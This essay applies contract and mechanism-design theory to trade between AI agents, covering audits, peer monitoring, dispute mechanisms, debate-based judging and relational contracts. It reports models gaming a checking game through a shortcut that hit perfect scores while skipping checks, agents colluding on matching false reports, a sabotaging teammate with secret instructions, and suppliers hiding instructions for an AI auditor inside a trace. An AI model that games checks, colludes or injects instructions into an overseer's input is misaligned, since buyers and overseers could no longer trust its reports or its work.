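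Because failures are partly random, a careful team also pays sometimes. In the data-cleaning job, a penalty of 25 for each agent after a failed batch deters carelessness, just as it did with a single supplier. Two careful agents still fail one batch in ten, so each pays 2.5 per job on average. If one of them is careless, half the batches fail and each pays 12.5 on average, so a careful agent would probably rather not join a team with a careless partner.

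The outsider also gains when the team fails. If the buyer collects the penalties, it receives 50 for a failed batch, so it has a reason to send a corrupt file unless a pass is worth at least 50 more to it than a fail. With ten agents paying 25 each, the figure is 250. An outsider can also bribe a member. In the exact-output example, it could pay one agent 1.1 to slack off very slightly and then collect almost the whole output of 2. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, use the outsider's incentive problem to explain why firms more often supervise their workers, even though group penalties would save the cost of supervision.

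The team could destroy the forfeited output instead, but after a bad result every member would prefer to cancel the contract and share the output. An outsider with a claim to the money will block that. Rasmusen also suggests imposing the penalty automatically, before anyone can renegotiate. This should be easier for AI agents if a program holds their deposits.

Rasmusen shows that members who dislike risk can do without an outsider. Suppose ten agents miss their target, produce 100, and can each lose up to 50. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one agent drawn at random pays 50 and the other nine share the resulting 150. Under a "massacre" contract, nine agents pay 50 each and one collects 550. If any contract that shares out the whole output works, the massacre does too, because it is the riskiest lottery available. But each agent receives 10 on average under both contracts, the same as with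 equal sharing, so the lottery adds no deterrent for an agent that cares only about average earnings. A company that runs thousands of agents probably comes close to caring only about the average.

### Paying agents on each other's reports

Agents that work on related tasks can often judge each other better than the buyer can. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies contracts that make use of this. In its model, the tasks lie along a line, each has one of two possible answers, and neighbouring tasks tend to have the same answer. An agent learns the answer to its task if it works and can only guess if it shirks.

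Suppose the customer file has been through a software migration, and each agent has to check whether its section survived intact. The two answers are equally likely, and neighbouring sections have the same answer 90% of the time. The buyer knows the answer for the first section, so it pays the agent on the second section a bonus for reporting the same answer. An agent that does the work earns the bonus 90% of the time, compared with 50% for one that guesses. If the work costs 10, the bonus again has to be 25.

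The second agent now has a reason to work regardless of what the others do, so the buyer can pay the agent on the third section a bonus for matching the second agent's report. This bonus is also 25. It would have to be 31.25 if the buyer compared the third section directly with the first, because those two sections match only 82% of the time.

Ichihashi and colleagues prove that a chain like this is the cheapest contract under which rational agents have no reason to expect anyone to shirk. Mutual monitoring can cost less, but it can fail because an agent that expects its partner to guess gains nothing by working. The chain works best when the tasks are close together, but the buyer may learn more from tasks that are further apart. Ichihashi and colleagues solve this by keeping the assignments confidential. The buyer usually gives the agents tasks that are far apart, but occasionally gives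 two of them nearly the same task, with a large bonus for matching.

Unlike a group penalty, this makes an agent's pay depend on one neighbour instead of the whole team. But the neighbours can collude. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies this problem among agents who share information that the principal lacks. If the second agent tells the third what it reported, the third can collect its bonus without working. Under mutual monitoring, two agents that run on the same model might both guess "intact" without communicating.

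Monitoring other agents can also reduce a team's output. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents cook soup in a video game, and in most of the 720 episodes one agent had secret instructions to misbehave. The others named that agent in at least 88% of those episodes, but teams recovered only when the message naming it also explained what had gone wrong. Telling the agents to identify any misbehaving teammate helped against the most damaging kind of misbehavior, but it cut the output of teams that had no misbehaving agent by 37.5%.

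Letting agents punish each other looks worse. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models contributed to a common pool, saw each other's contributions, and could then pay to penalise each other. Such punishment sustains cooperation in human groups, but here it brought no gain at any model size, and at some sizes the models punished high contributors more than low ones. It seems safer to have the contract set the payments and the agents only report.

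### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

In the chain of section reports, agents learn what they need to judge a neighbour by doing their own work. Often, though, checking is a separate task that burdens the checker and mainly benefits someone else. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents a text game built around this problem, called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game.

Each of two agents chooses from several options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. An agent that checks for the other pays 0.10 and gives up a small job worth 0.35, but it can then post an anonymous warning. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing its best safe option, and each agent earns another 0.50 if both do so.

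Malenfant's analysis assumes that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly. If both agents check, each earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55, compared with 0.35 if neither does. If only one checks, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. Both are therefore better off if both check, but a selfish agent will check only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will too.

To remove this uncertainty, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if and only if the tested agent checked. Success was worth 1 to the team, and the tested agent received a share *α* of it. If a check costs *k*, a selfish agent should check when

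*α ≥ 0.35 + k*.

Five models each made 3,015 decisions, 45 for each of 67 combinations of share and cost. In 1,395 of each model's decisions, the agent's share was too low to make checking worth its cost.

| Model | Average distance from the predicted boundary | Checked when its share was 0.05 too low | Checked in all losing decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 0% |
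| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No boundary | 66.9% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | No boundary | 99.8% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts for selfish agents. Fable nearly always checked, even though checking lowered its own payoff. It understood the payoffs, since it answered every question about them correctly, and in some of its explanations it said that it would not risk the other agent's safety for a small private gain.

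Opus is harder to classify. Its switching point was close to the prediction for a selfish agent, but it checked about 59% of the time when its share was more than 0.05 too low, far more often than when its share was just below the boundary.

A contract that assumes selfish agents can rule out deals that would work. If a check costs 0.20 and the reward is 1, a selfish agent needs a share of 0.55 before it will check. Two such agents would need 1.10, so no split makes both check, which is Holmström's problem again. If one agent instead behaves like Fable, it can take 0.45 and leave 0.55 for a selfish partner.

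But Fable's generosity did not carry over to the full game, where its partner was unscripted. It checked at 26.7% of its opportunities when a check cost 0.10 and at 5.6% when it cost 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. A generous agent's operator also bears the losses, so the operator has a reason to change the agent's instructions or switch to another model. It is therefore safer to assume selfishness when setting pay, even though that assumption poorly predicts how some models behave.

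Group rewards also get weaker as the team grows, because everyone can lose the reward if one agent doesn't check. In a team of ten, a selfish agent should check only if each of the other nine is at least 98.8% likely to do so. Opus checked 90% of the time in teams of two but only 14.7% of the time in teams of ten. In teams of ten, GPT-5.6 Sol still checked 96% of the time, but its teams succeeded in only 68.9% of games because all ten agents had to choose correctly.

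### A perfect record with almost no checking

Malenfant also let models rewrite their own prompts in the full game, using a method called GEPA that showed each model its earlier attempts and scores. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Muse had found a regularity in the game. The unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, so an agent could take the second-highest. Malenfant then kept the new prompts fixed and changed the regularity. Success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the values, and to 0% when the lowest-value option was the unsafe one. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in those two versions.

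Before the change, both agents chose correctly every time, so a contract that paid a bonus based only on whether both chose correctly would have recorded full compliance. The results would not have shown which agents were relying on the shortcut. Opus reached 100% with each of three separately optimised prompts. It checked every time with one prompt and kept succeeding after the regularity changed, but with the other two it hardly ever checked and failed just as Muse did.

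If the regularity never changes, a checker that relies on it instead of doing the checks gets the same result with less work. But buyers often pay for checking to protect themselves against unusual cases, which this shortcut can miss. In the data-cleaning job, the checker might notice that all the finder's invented addresses lack a postcode, reject those, and approve the rest unread. This would work until the finder started inventing postcodes too, and the checker would then approve the fake addresses.

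The contract could pay for each check instead, but then the agents would also check when it makes no difference. Malenfant's training method, CREDIT, is meant to avoid both problems. It uses sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, and gives credit for a check only if the result, after costs, is better than it would have been without one. With CREDIT, Muse checked and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. But in the version where the lowest-value option was unsafe, only 7.3% of its checks improved the result, because picking the highest-value option would have been right anyway.

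A buyer can't choose how a supplier trains its agents, but it can plant cases that break the usual pattern. If the cases are independent, Muse's shortcut would pass three in a row about 0.2% of the time, compared with 71% for its original prompt.

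## Settling disputes about facts that only the parties know

Sometimes both agents already know the facts in dispute. In the hold-up example, the special tool cost the supplier 60 and was worth 100 to the buyer, but only the two agents could tell whether it was any good. An adjudicator can still establish what each agent said about the tool and whether the buyer then paid for it, and economists have designed schemes that use those statements and the buyer's decision as evidence.

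### Making a lie expensive

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, worked out the general form of these schemes. For the special tool, the contract could work like this:

1. The buyer reports that the tool is good or that it is worthless. If it reports "good", it pays 80 and the matter ends.
2. If it reports "worthless", the supplier can let that stand, and the buyer keeps the program for nothing. Or the supplier can challenge the report.
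3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 60 to an outsider. It can then buy the tool for 40 or give it back. If it buys, the outsider passes the 60 on to the supplier. If it gives the tool back, the supplier also pays the outsider 60.

The table shows what each side ends up with, leaving out the cost of building the tool.

| What happens | Good tool: buyer, supplier | Worthless tool: buyer, supplier |
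|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports "good" | 20, 80 | −80, 80 |
| Buyer reports "worthless", no challenge | 100, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Challenge, and the buyer buys | 0, 100 | −100, 100 |
| Challenge, and the buyer gives the tool back | −60, −60 | −60, −60 |

The reasoning starts from the last step, when the buyer has lost its 60 either way, so it buys a good tool for 40 and gives back a worthless one. The supplier can predict this, so it challenges only when the tool is good, which earns it 100 instead of nothing. The buyer can predict the challenge, so it tells the truth, because lying about a good tool would leave it with 0 instead of 20. Nobody pays a fine, and the supplier earns 80 for a tool that cost it 60.

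The adjudicator needs no skill here, since a simple program could collect the fines. Moore and Repullo show that when the parties can pay each other, this method can enforce almost any rule that links outcomes to what the parties know. It takes at most three stages and, under reasonable conditions, works with only two parties.

In 1999 Maskin and Tirole argued that if both parties know a fact, a scheme like this one can get them to reveal it, so a court's inability to verify the fact need not limit what they can achieve. Their argument would undercut much of the work on incomplete contracts, including Grossman and Hart's case for using ownership to deal with hold-up. Maskin later asked why, in that case, real institutions don't perform as well as these schemes should.

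The scheme has limits even in theory. It relies on the buyer still wanting a good tool, so it can't settle whether the addresses in a discarded batch were lazy guesses. Software adds another problem, because a buyer that has copied the tool loses nothing by giving it back. To prevent this, the buyer would have to try the tool on a machine it doesn't control.

### Side deals

Suppose the tool is worthless and the supplier challenges anyway. The buyer has paid its 60. If it gives the tool back, the supplier also pays 60 and the outsider keeps 120. If the buyer pretends to want the tool, the outsider has to hand over the 60 and the supplier pays no fine, so the two agents are 120 better off together. Both can gain by agreeing to this and splitting the 120.

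With an equal split, the supplier ends up with −60 + 60 = 0, so the false challenge costs it nothing. A supplier that can get 70% of the 120 ends up with −60 + 84 = 24, which is more than the 20 it would earn by building a good tool, so it delivers rubbish and makes a false challenge. The contract can forbid side deals, but the outsider would have to detect them. The outsider is also a risk, since it makes money when the agents quarrel.

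### Small doubts

The reasoning above assumes that each agent knows the tool's quality, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows that even slight doubt about this can make the scheme fail.

Suppose the tool is equally likely to be good or worthless. The supplier misjudges it about once in 100 times, and the buyer, which knows its own records better, about once in 10,000. The supplier believes the tool is good, but the buyer reports "worthless". If the supplier expects the buyer to be truthful, it should conclude that the buyer found the tool worthless. By the formula that Aghion and colleagues use, the buyer is then about 99.5% likely to be right. A challenge would almost certainly cost the supplier 60, so it does not challenge the report. But then a buyer with a good tool can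 report "worthless" and keep the tool without paying, so the parties cannot sustain an agreement in which the buyer always tells the truth.

Aghion and colleagues prove that with this pattern of errors, the agents' behaviour doesn't approach truth-telling even as the error rates approach zero. This remains true when the agents are allowed to act partly at random.

If the pattern is slightly different, the scheme also has an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports low quality and the seller never challenges the report. The seller does not challenge because it expects that the buyer would take a challenge as a sign of poor quality and refuse the good.

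The problem extends to every staged scheme for rules that violate Maskin monotonicity. Under this condition, an outcome that is right in one situation must also be right in any other where nobody likes it less relative to the alternatives. A price that rises with quality violates the condition. If 10 is the right price for a poor good, it would also have to be the right price for a better one, because the seller likes a sale at 10 just as much and the buyer likes it at least as much.

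*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that these doubts are too general, because a party usually knows its own preferences better than anyone else. If each party is certain of its own preferences and only slightly unsure of the other's, two-stage schemes such as an accept-or-decline price still work, but longer ones, such as the three-stage challenge scheme, often don't.

### What happened in the laboratory

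*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) found a more basic problem, that people take revenge. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), an earlier version of the study, gives the full design. Students in Melbourne played buyers and sellers, with a new partner in each of the first ten rounds. A seller could spend 30 to make a good worth 120 to the buyer, or 120 to make one worth 260. Both players saw the good's value. The buyer then announced a value between 100 and 300, which set the price. If the buyer truthfully announced 260, the price was 190 and each side earned 70.

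If the seller challenged, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could buy the good for 5 more than the value it had announced. If the buyer bought, the seller received the 250. If the buyer refused, nobody got the good and the seller also lost 250.

The theory predicted that every seller would make the better good and every buyer would tell the truth. After sellers had made the better good, 54% of buyers told a small lie (up to 60 below the true value), and sellers challenged only about a quarter of those lies. The sellers were right to be cautious, since buyers refused the offer in 43 of the 52 cases where a seller challenged a lie of any size. Pairs earned an average of 7 per round, while the theory predicted 140 with the scheme and 90 without it. When the students could opt out in ten further rounds, at least one partner did so in 65% of cases.

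The low cost of revenge explains the refusals. A buyer who announces 240 for a good worth 260 can buy it for 245 after a challenge, and gains 15. Refusing costs the buyer that 15, and it costs the seller 745 (the price of 245, the reward of 250 and the fine of 250). A buyer will refuse if they are willing to give up just over two cents for every dollar the seller loses.

Confusion explains some of the results. The *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) describes another group of students who received an explanation of their partners' incentives and practised for six rounds against a computer that maximised its earnings.

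| After the seller made the better good | Standard training | Intensive training |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who told a small lie | 54% | 19% |
| Small lies that sellers challenged | 26% | 72% |
| Justified challenges that buyers refused | 83% | 49% |
| Earnings per pair, over all rounds | 7 | 54.5 |

That is a big improvement, but the pairs still earned less than they could have without the scheme.

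Smaller fines brought a different problem. With a fine of 80 and lower prices, a truthful buyer of the better good earned 90 if the seller accepted the announcement and lost 80 if the seller challenged it and the buyer refused the offer. Announcing the lowest possible value guaranteed the buyer at least 75, and buyers did this in 41% of cases.

Fehr and colleagues then redesigned the scheme so that the seller also announces a value and pays a fine as soon as the two announcements differ. A seller facing a lying buyer has therefore already lost money, which makes a challenge cheaper and gives the seller a motive for revenge too. About three-quarters of buyers told the truth after the seller had made the better good, up from 37%.

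### Would AI agents do better?

All of these experiments tested people, so what follows about AI agents is argument.

The scheme requires agents to think two steps ahead, which should be easy for a current model. Results from the intensive training suggest that this alone would remove much of the trouble. An agent that cares only about its operator's earnings also won't give up 15 to hurt a stranger, but language models may not be like this. In Malenfant's game, one model gave up its own payoff almost every time to protect its partner, and in other experiments models paid to punish partners who had contributed generously. If hurting the other party costs only two cents on the dollar, even slight spite learned from the training data would be enough to make an agent do it.

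A perfectly calculating agent can also have a reason to retaliate. A company whose agents buy many tools may want to be known for never buying after a challenge. Returning a good tool instead of buying it costs the company 60, but each later lie that a supplier is afraid to challenge brings in 80 more than the truth would, so the company recovers its loss with the next tool. The reputation stops being profitable once suppliers hear about it before they build. The company could keep to such a policy more reliably than an angry student could, by writing it into the agent's instructions.

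Side deals become harder if a program holds both agents' deposits and pays out by fixed rules. But the program can't detect a payment the two companies make elsewhere, such as a discount on the next job.

The small doubts seem the hardest to remove. Better calculation makes them worse, if anything, because the supplier holds back when it draws the correct inference from the buyer's report. Two agents that run on the same model may reason alike, but only one has worked with the buyer's customers. They could reduce this difference in experience by running the tool together on shared records, which would also produce evidence that an adjudicator could use directly.

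### An auditor that takes sides

If the agents need a third party to check the facts, they have to worry about whether it will report them honestly. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Tirole modelled a supervisor who sometimes finds proof of what a worker did. The supervisor can't fake this proof but can hide it, and the worker may bribe the supervisor to do so.

In the audits described earlier, a careless supplier faced a penalty of 100, so it would pay an auditor up to 100 to hide the finding. One defence is to give the penalty to the auditor as a reward for reporting it, who then gains nothing by taking a smaller bribe. If paying in secret is difficult enough that a bribe of 100 is worth only 60 to the auditor, a reward of 60 is enough.

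That works if the auditor can only hide evidence. An auditor that can also invent it will threaten honest suppliers with a bad report. The buyer can instead pay a flat fee and have a second auditor recheck one clean report in ten. If the second auditor catches 80% of careless work, an auditor that took a bribe has an 8% chance of being caught, so the fine must exceed 100/0.08 = 1,250 to outweigh a bribe of 100. Honest auditors would sometimes pay that fine too, because the second auditor makes mistakes.

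A supplier may not need to bribe an AI auditor, because the supplier wrote the trace and can hide instructions to the auditor in it.

Agents can also collude by giving matching false reports. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) had two workers each report to an employer whether they were beginners or experts. Two beginners earned 2 each if they both told the truth and 4 each, at the employer's expense, if they both claimed to be experts. When both lied, neither could gain by being the only one to switch to the truth. According to the theory, this problem is unavoidable because any scheme that supports truthful reports no matter what the workers believe about each other also supports the outcome they like best.

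Workers answered more truthfully when they had to type "I am an expert" instead of "Option B". A contract could ask each agent to state "I opened every order" instead of setting a field to "true". It is unclear whether this would work on language models, since Shi and colleagues found that some models treat their announcements as binding and others don't.

### A judge that knows less than the parties

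The judge in a dispute between AI agents may well be a cheaper model than either of them. One proposal, which AI safety researchers call debate, is to let the parties' models argue against each other, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

Debate has worked best where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models defended opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Weaker models judged correctly 76% of the time with the debate and 48% without it, while people judged correctly 88% of the time with it and 60% without. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) reports a similar advantage when the judge lacked the text, but no consistent advantage when the judge could see everything the debaters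 saw.

Later results are encouraging for human judges but less so for overseers much weaker than the models they oversee. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged disputed factual claims about 10 percentage points more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) scored models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind an opponent would take about one point in eleven. It estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker than the model it oversees would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game and only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games.

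Even a mediocre judge can make a contract work. If a judge is right 76% of the time, whichever party is at fault, its detection rate is 0.76 and its false alarm rate is 0.24. If it judges every job, a penalty of 10/(0.76 − 0.24) = 19.2 for each verdict against the supplier makes care worthwhile. But a careful supplier would lose 4.6 per job to wrong verdicts, nearly half of what care costs it, and would want a higher fee.

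Debate probably wouldn't work as well for trade disputes as it did for Khan's stories. In that experiment, both debaters had read the same text, and a program confirmed that their quotations were genuine. A buyer arguing that an address is a lazy guess may have no evidence except months of experience with its customers, and the supplier can make up experience of its own. So debate needs records that both sides can search and the judge can check.

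### Panels that make the same mistakes

The agents could also appoint several judges and go by the majority. If each of three judges is wrong 13% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 4.6% of the time. But in the contract tests by Arbel and Hoffman, models' errors had an average correlation of 0.54.

A simple way to represent this is to suppose that in 54% of cases all the judges give the same verdict, as if they were one judge, and that otherwise they decide independently. The majority is then wrong with probability

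*0.54 × 0.13 + 0.46 × 0.046 ≈ 0.09*.

Three judges cut the errors from 13% to 9%, and a hundred would still leave 7%. Replacing one judge with one that errs differently, such as a person or a program that checks one narrow point, would probably help more than adding ten of the same kind. Using the same model for every judge also makes the panel easier to attack, because a supplier that finds an argument that fools one judge can probably fool them all. Drawing the panel at random from several developers' models after the dispute begins makes such an argument harder to find.

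### Choosing a method

Two agents could go through each term of their contract in this order:

1. Look for a record that the party at fault couldn't have written. If one exists, use random audits, provided that the party can pay a penalty large enough to deter a breach. An address with an invented order number is a case for an audit.
2. If there is no such record, ask whether both agents know the fact and whether somebody still has to make a purchase that depends on it. The special tool meets both conditions. A batch that the buyer has already used doesn't.
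3. Before agreeing on a challenge scheme, have both agents grade some trial tools separately. If their grades ever differ, the supplier has grounds to doubt itself later, and the scheme is unsafe. Both should also deposit their fines in advance with an outsider that neither can pay off. If the tool is expensive, they should try the scheme on a few cheap ones first, to see whether the buyer really does buy after a justified challenge.
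4. For everything else, such as whether a supplier took reasonable care, use a panel. Give it the records that both sides can search, let each side's model argue, and test it beforehand on cases with known answers. The penalty has to be large enough to make up for the panel's errors.
5. If the panel does hardly better than chance on the test cases, leave the penalty out. It would fall on careful and careless suppliers alike.

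## Keeping terms that no third party can check

A supplier may take reasonable care even if no judge can tell whether it did, because it wants the next job. Economists call an agreement that rests on this motive a relational contract. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) explain in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that such a contract can depend on results that only the two parties see, or that would be impractical to describe in advance. A ban on lazy guesses suits this kind of contract because the buyer and the supplier can both recognise a lazy guess. But each side will keep the agreement only while the future relationship is worth more to it than breaking its word.

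### The value of the next job

Suppose the supplier earns a profit of 4 on each careful job and, as before, saves 10 by being careless. The buyer always notices carelessness and never hires a careless supplier again. The supplier values a profit on the next job at a fraction of the same profit today, and this fraction is called the discount factor, *δ*. For agents that trade every hour, interest hardly matters, so *δ* is mostly the chance that there will be a next job.

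A supplier that is always careful expects *4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ)*. A careless one earns 14 once and then nothing. Care is worthwhile if

*4/(1 − δ) ≥ 14*, or *δ ≥ 10/14 ≈ 0.71*.

The relationship doesn't have to be very long, since a series lasts only 3.5 jobs on average if each job has a 71% chance of leading to another. But its end has to stay uncertain. If both agents know that job 20 is the last, the supplier has no reason to take care on it. Nothing the supplier does on job 19 can then affect job 20, so it has no reason to take care on job 19 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job.

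Now suppose the buyer can't see carelessness directly and runs its own test, based on what both agents know about the customers. No adjudicator could repeat this test, but both agents see the result. As with the acceptance test, 10% of careful batches and 50% of careless ones fail. The buyer leaves after the first failure.

If *V* is what the relationship is worth to a careful supplier, then *V = 4 + 0.9δV*, which gives *V = 4/(1 − 0.9δ)*. One careless job lowers the chance of keeping the relationship by 40 percentage points, so care is worthwhile if

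*0.4 × δV ≥ 10*, or *δ ≥ 10/10.6 ≈ 0.94*.

The effect of noise is even clearer in the largest temptation the supplier would resist when *δ* is fixed at 0.95. If the buyer always sees carelessness, that temptation is 76. If carelessness instead raises the chance of losing the relationship by only 40 percentage points, that change alone would cut the figure to about 30. But careful suppliers also sometimes lose the relationship through bad luck, which reduces its value from 80 to 28, so the supplier resists a temptation of only 10.5.

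A buyer can do better by forgiving some failures. With a *δ* of 0.99, it needs to leave after only about one in six, chosen at random, which raises the relationship's value to the supplier from 37 to 150. Bad luck still costs the supplier 2.5 per job on average, the same as the smallest formal penalty based on a single failed test. So if the supplier's profit were below 2.5 per job, no amount of patience would make this agreement work.

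Ending a good relationship is a wasteful punishment, and the parties can often use payments instead. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that if both sides see the result and care only about average earnings, they can do as well as possible with bonuses and the same terms on every job. For example, the buyer could lower its fixed fee and promise 25 for each pass. Nobody can force the buyer to pay, but the supplier will stop working for it if it doesn't. If the buyer now gets the profit of 4 per job, it keeps its promise when *4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 25*, or *δ ≥ 0.86*. This condition is easier to meet than 0.94 because an unlucky supplier loses only a bonus and keeps its customer.

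### Evaluations that only the buyer sees

The bonus no longer works if the supplier can't see the test result. The buyer could save 25 by reporting a failure, and the supplier couldn't distinguish a dishonest report from bad luck.

Bentley MacLeod studied this problem in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (2003). The buyer must pay the same amount whatever it reports, so that it has no reason to lie, but the supplier must receive less after a bad report, so that it has a reason to be careful. Someone else must therefore receive the difference. In the example, the buyer would pay 25 every time, and an outsider would collect the 25 after a failure. This costs the two agents 2.5 per careful job. MacLeod also found that if the supplier has no information about how the buyer judged the work, the best contract pays the same for every evaluation except the worst.

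The buyer can reduce the waste by delaying its reports, as William Fuchs showed in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (2007). Suppose the buyer reports on two jobs at a time, and the outsider collects 250 only if both failed. Carelessness on one job raises the chance of this from 1% to 5%, which costs the supplier 0.04 × 250 = 10 on average. The average loss is still 2.5, but it now covers two jobs instead of one. The supplier mustn't learn the first result early, because after a pass it could be careless on the second job without risking a penalty.

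An AI buyer may be able to share its private judgment in a way that a human manager can't. It could put a copy of its evaluator, with fixed instructions and the relevant records, on a machine that neither side controls, and both agents would receive the verdict. An adjudicator might also accept that verdict. The buyer could still bias the evaluator before handing it over, so the supplier would want to test it on some old batches first.

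### Formal terms that weaken trust

Almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement, as Watson (2021) points out in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, and each can strengthen the other. Suppose the data-cleaning contract also includes random audits, from which a careless supplier expects to lose 5 in penalties. Its net gain from carelessness falls from 10 to 5, and if the buyer otherwise sees everything, the required discount factor falls from 0.71 to 0.56.

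A formal contract can also do harm by giving the parties something to fall back on if their relational contract breaks down. A 1994 paper by Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, discussed in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, showed that if the objective measures available to a formal contract are good enough, the parties may be unable to sustain a relational contract at all.

Suppose that after a breach, the buyer and the supplier stop trusting each other and switch to a contract based on the acceptance test, which earns the supplier *x* per job. A breach then costs the supplier only 4 − *x* on each later job, so the discount factor must be at least 10/(14 − *x*).

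| Supplier's profit per job after a breach | Lowest discount factor that supports care |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.91 |

A supplier with a discount factor of 0.85 can be trusted if the fallback earns it 2, but not if it earns 3. Improving the formal contract enough to raise the fallback from 2 to 3 would therefore cut the supplier's profit from 4 to 3. The two agents could agree never to trade again after a breach, but if a breach happened, both would probably prefer the fallback to not trading. A market in which suppliers find new buyers within minutes makes them harder to trust, just as a good fallback does.

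### Who controls the data and the tools

The parties can also agree in advance who will make the decisions that the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart proposed this remedy for hold-up, and Oliver Hart and John Moore extended it to larger groups of people and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990).

In the hold-up example, the special tool cost the supplier 60 and was worth 100 to the buyer, but the supplier could expect only 50 for it. Suppose the tool needs the buyer's address records to work, and the supplier could also use the tool and those records to check addresses for other customers, for a profit of 30. If the buyer controls the records, it can block that use, so the supplier doesn't build the tool. If the supplier controls the records, it builds the tool because it can expect 65, the same as when another buyer would have paid 30.

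Giving the supplier control of the records can discourage the buyer from documenting them. Suppose the buyer could spend 20 on documentation that would make the records worth 30 more to it with any supplier. If the buyer controls the records, it keeps the whole 30. If the supplier can deny it access, the buyer has to bargain and gets only 15, so it leaves the records undocumented. With these numbers the supplier should still have control, since the tool creates a gain of 40 and the documentation only 10.

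Unlike a coal mine, the same data can be used by two parties at once. The buyer could keep its records and give the supplier a permanent right to use them for checking addresses, which would make both investments worthwhile. The obstacle is privacy, because the buyer's customers may not want their addresses used in this way.

Hart and Moore also found that assets which are useless apart should have a single owner. If one company owns a matching program and another owns the only index it can search, each can demand better terms by threatening to withhold its asset.

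Baker and colleagues connect ownership to trust, because ownership affects how much a party gains by breaking a promise. Suppose the buyer has promised 25 for a well-cleaned file, which is worth 40 to it and 6 to anyone else. If the supplier worked on the buyer's own machine, the buyer already has the file and saves 25 by breaking its promise. If the supplier keeps the file until the buyer pays, a buyer that breaks its promise still has to bargain for the file. If they split the gain equally, the price is 6 + (40 − 6)/2 = 23, so breaking the promise saves only 2.

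But a supplier that owns the file has a reason to spend effort on features that other customers would pay for, because better outside offers let it charge the buyer more. It may also be tempted to break its promise if the outside price jumps. Baker and colleagues conclude that when outside prices vary widely, it can be better for the buyer to own the asset. A supplier that withholds the file until it is paid also has to keep the buyer from copying it before then, for example by showing a sample and encrypting the rest.

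### Short-lived agents and new names

All these calculations assume that the party that cheats is the one that later loses business. But a running copy of a language model may exist for only one job, and its operator bears any later loss. The copy will therefore be careful for the sake of later jobs only if its training or instructions make it care about them. Instructions can do this to some extent. In ContractSim, telling the models that dealings would repeat sharply reduced their breaches, even though each played only once.

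When the operator carries the reputation, a customer who needs only one job can still be safe, because later customers will hear about a breach. An operator of many agents doesn't necessarily become more trustworthy as it grows, though. If ten buyers would all leave after a breach, the operator has ten times as much to lose, but it can also be careless with all ten at once by changing a single shared prompt, so the threshold stays at 0.71.

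The buyer also has to guess how much the relationship is worth to the operator. An operator that is about to shut down its service has no reason to take care, but its agent may look the same to the buyer as before. Halac (2012) studies relational contracts in which the parties have incomplete information about the value of the relationship.

Updates make an agent's record less informative. Suppose one supplier in ten is careless, and an update has a 20% chance of replacing a supplier's habits with those of a randomly chosen supplier. Before the update, the chance that a supplier with 20 passes in a row is careless is below one in a million. After the update, it is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, however long the clean record. The contract should require the operator to announce updates, and the buyer should test or audit the first few batches after each one.

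An agent that can return under a new name may lose nothing by cheating. If newcomers earn the usual 4 per job from the start, a supplier can gain 10 by being careless, then carry on under a new name. With a discount factor of 0.95, deterring this would require an entry fee of about 10.5 for newcomers. Honest newcomers would pay it too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick made this point about online traders in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

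### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Reputation has another weakness when customers entrust an agent with money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that receives more business as its score rises and its record grows longer. In each period, the agent can either serve its customers and collect a fee, or take their money and start again with a poor reputation. A better reputation increases both the future business the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal.

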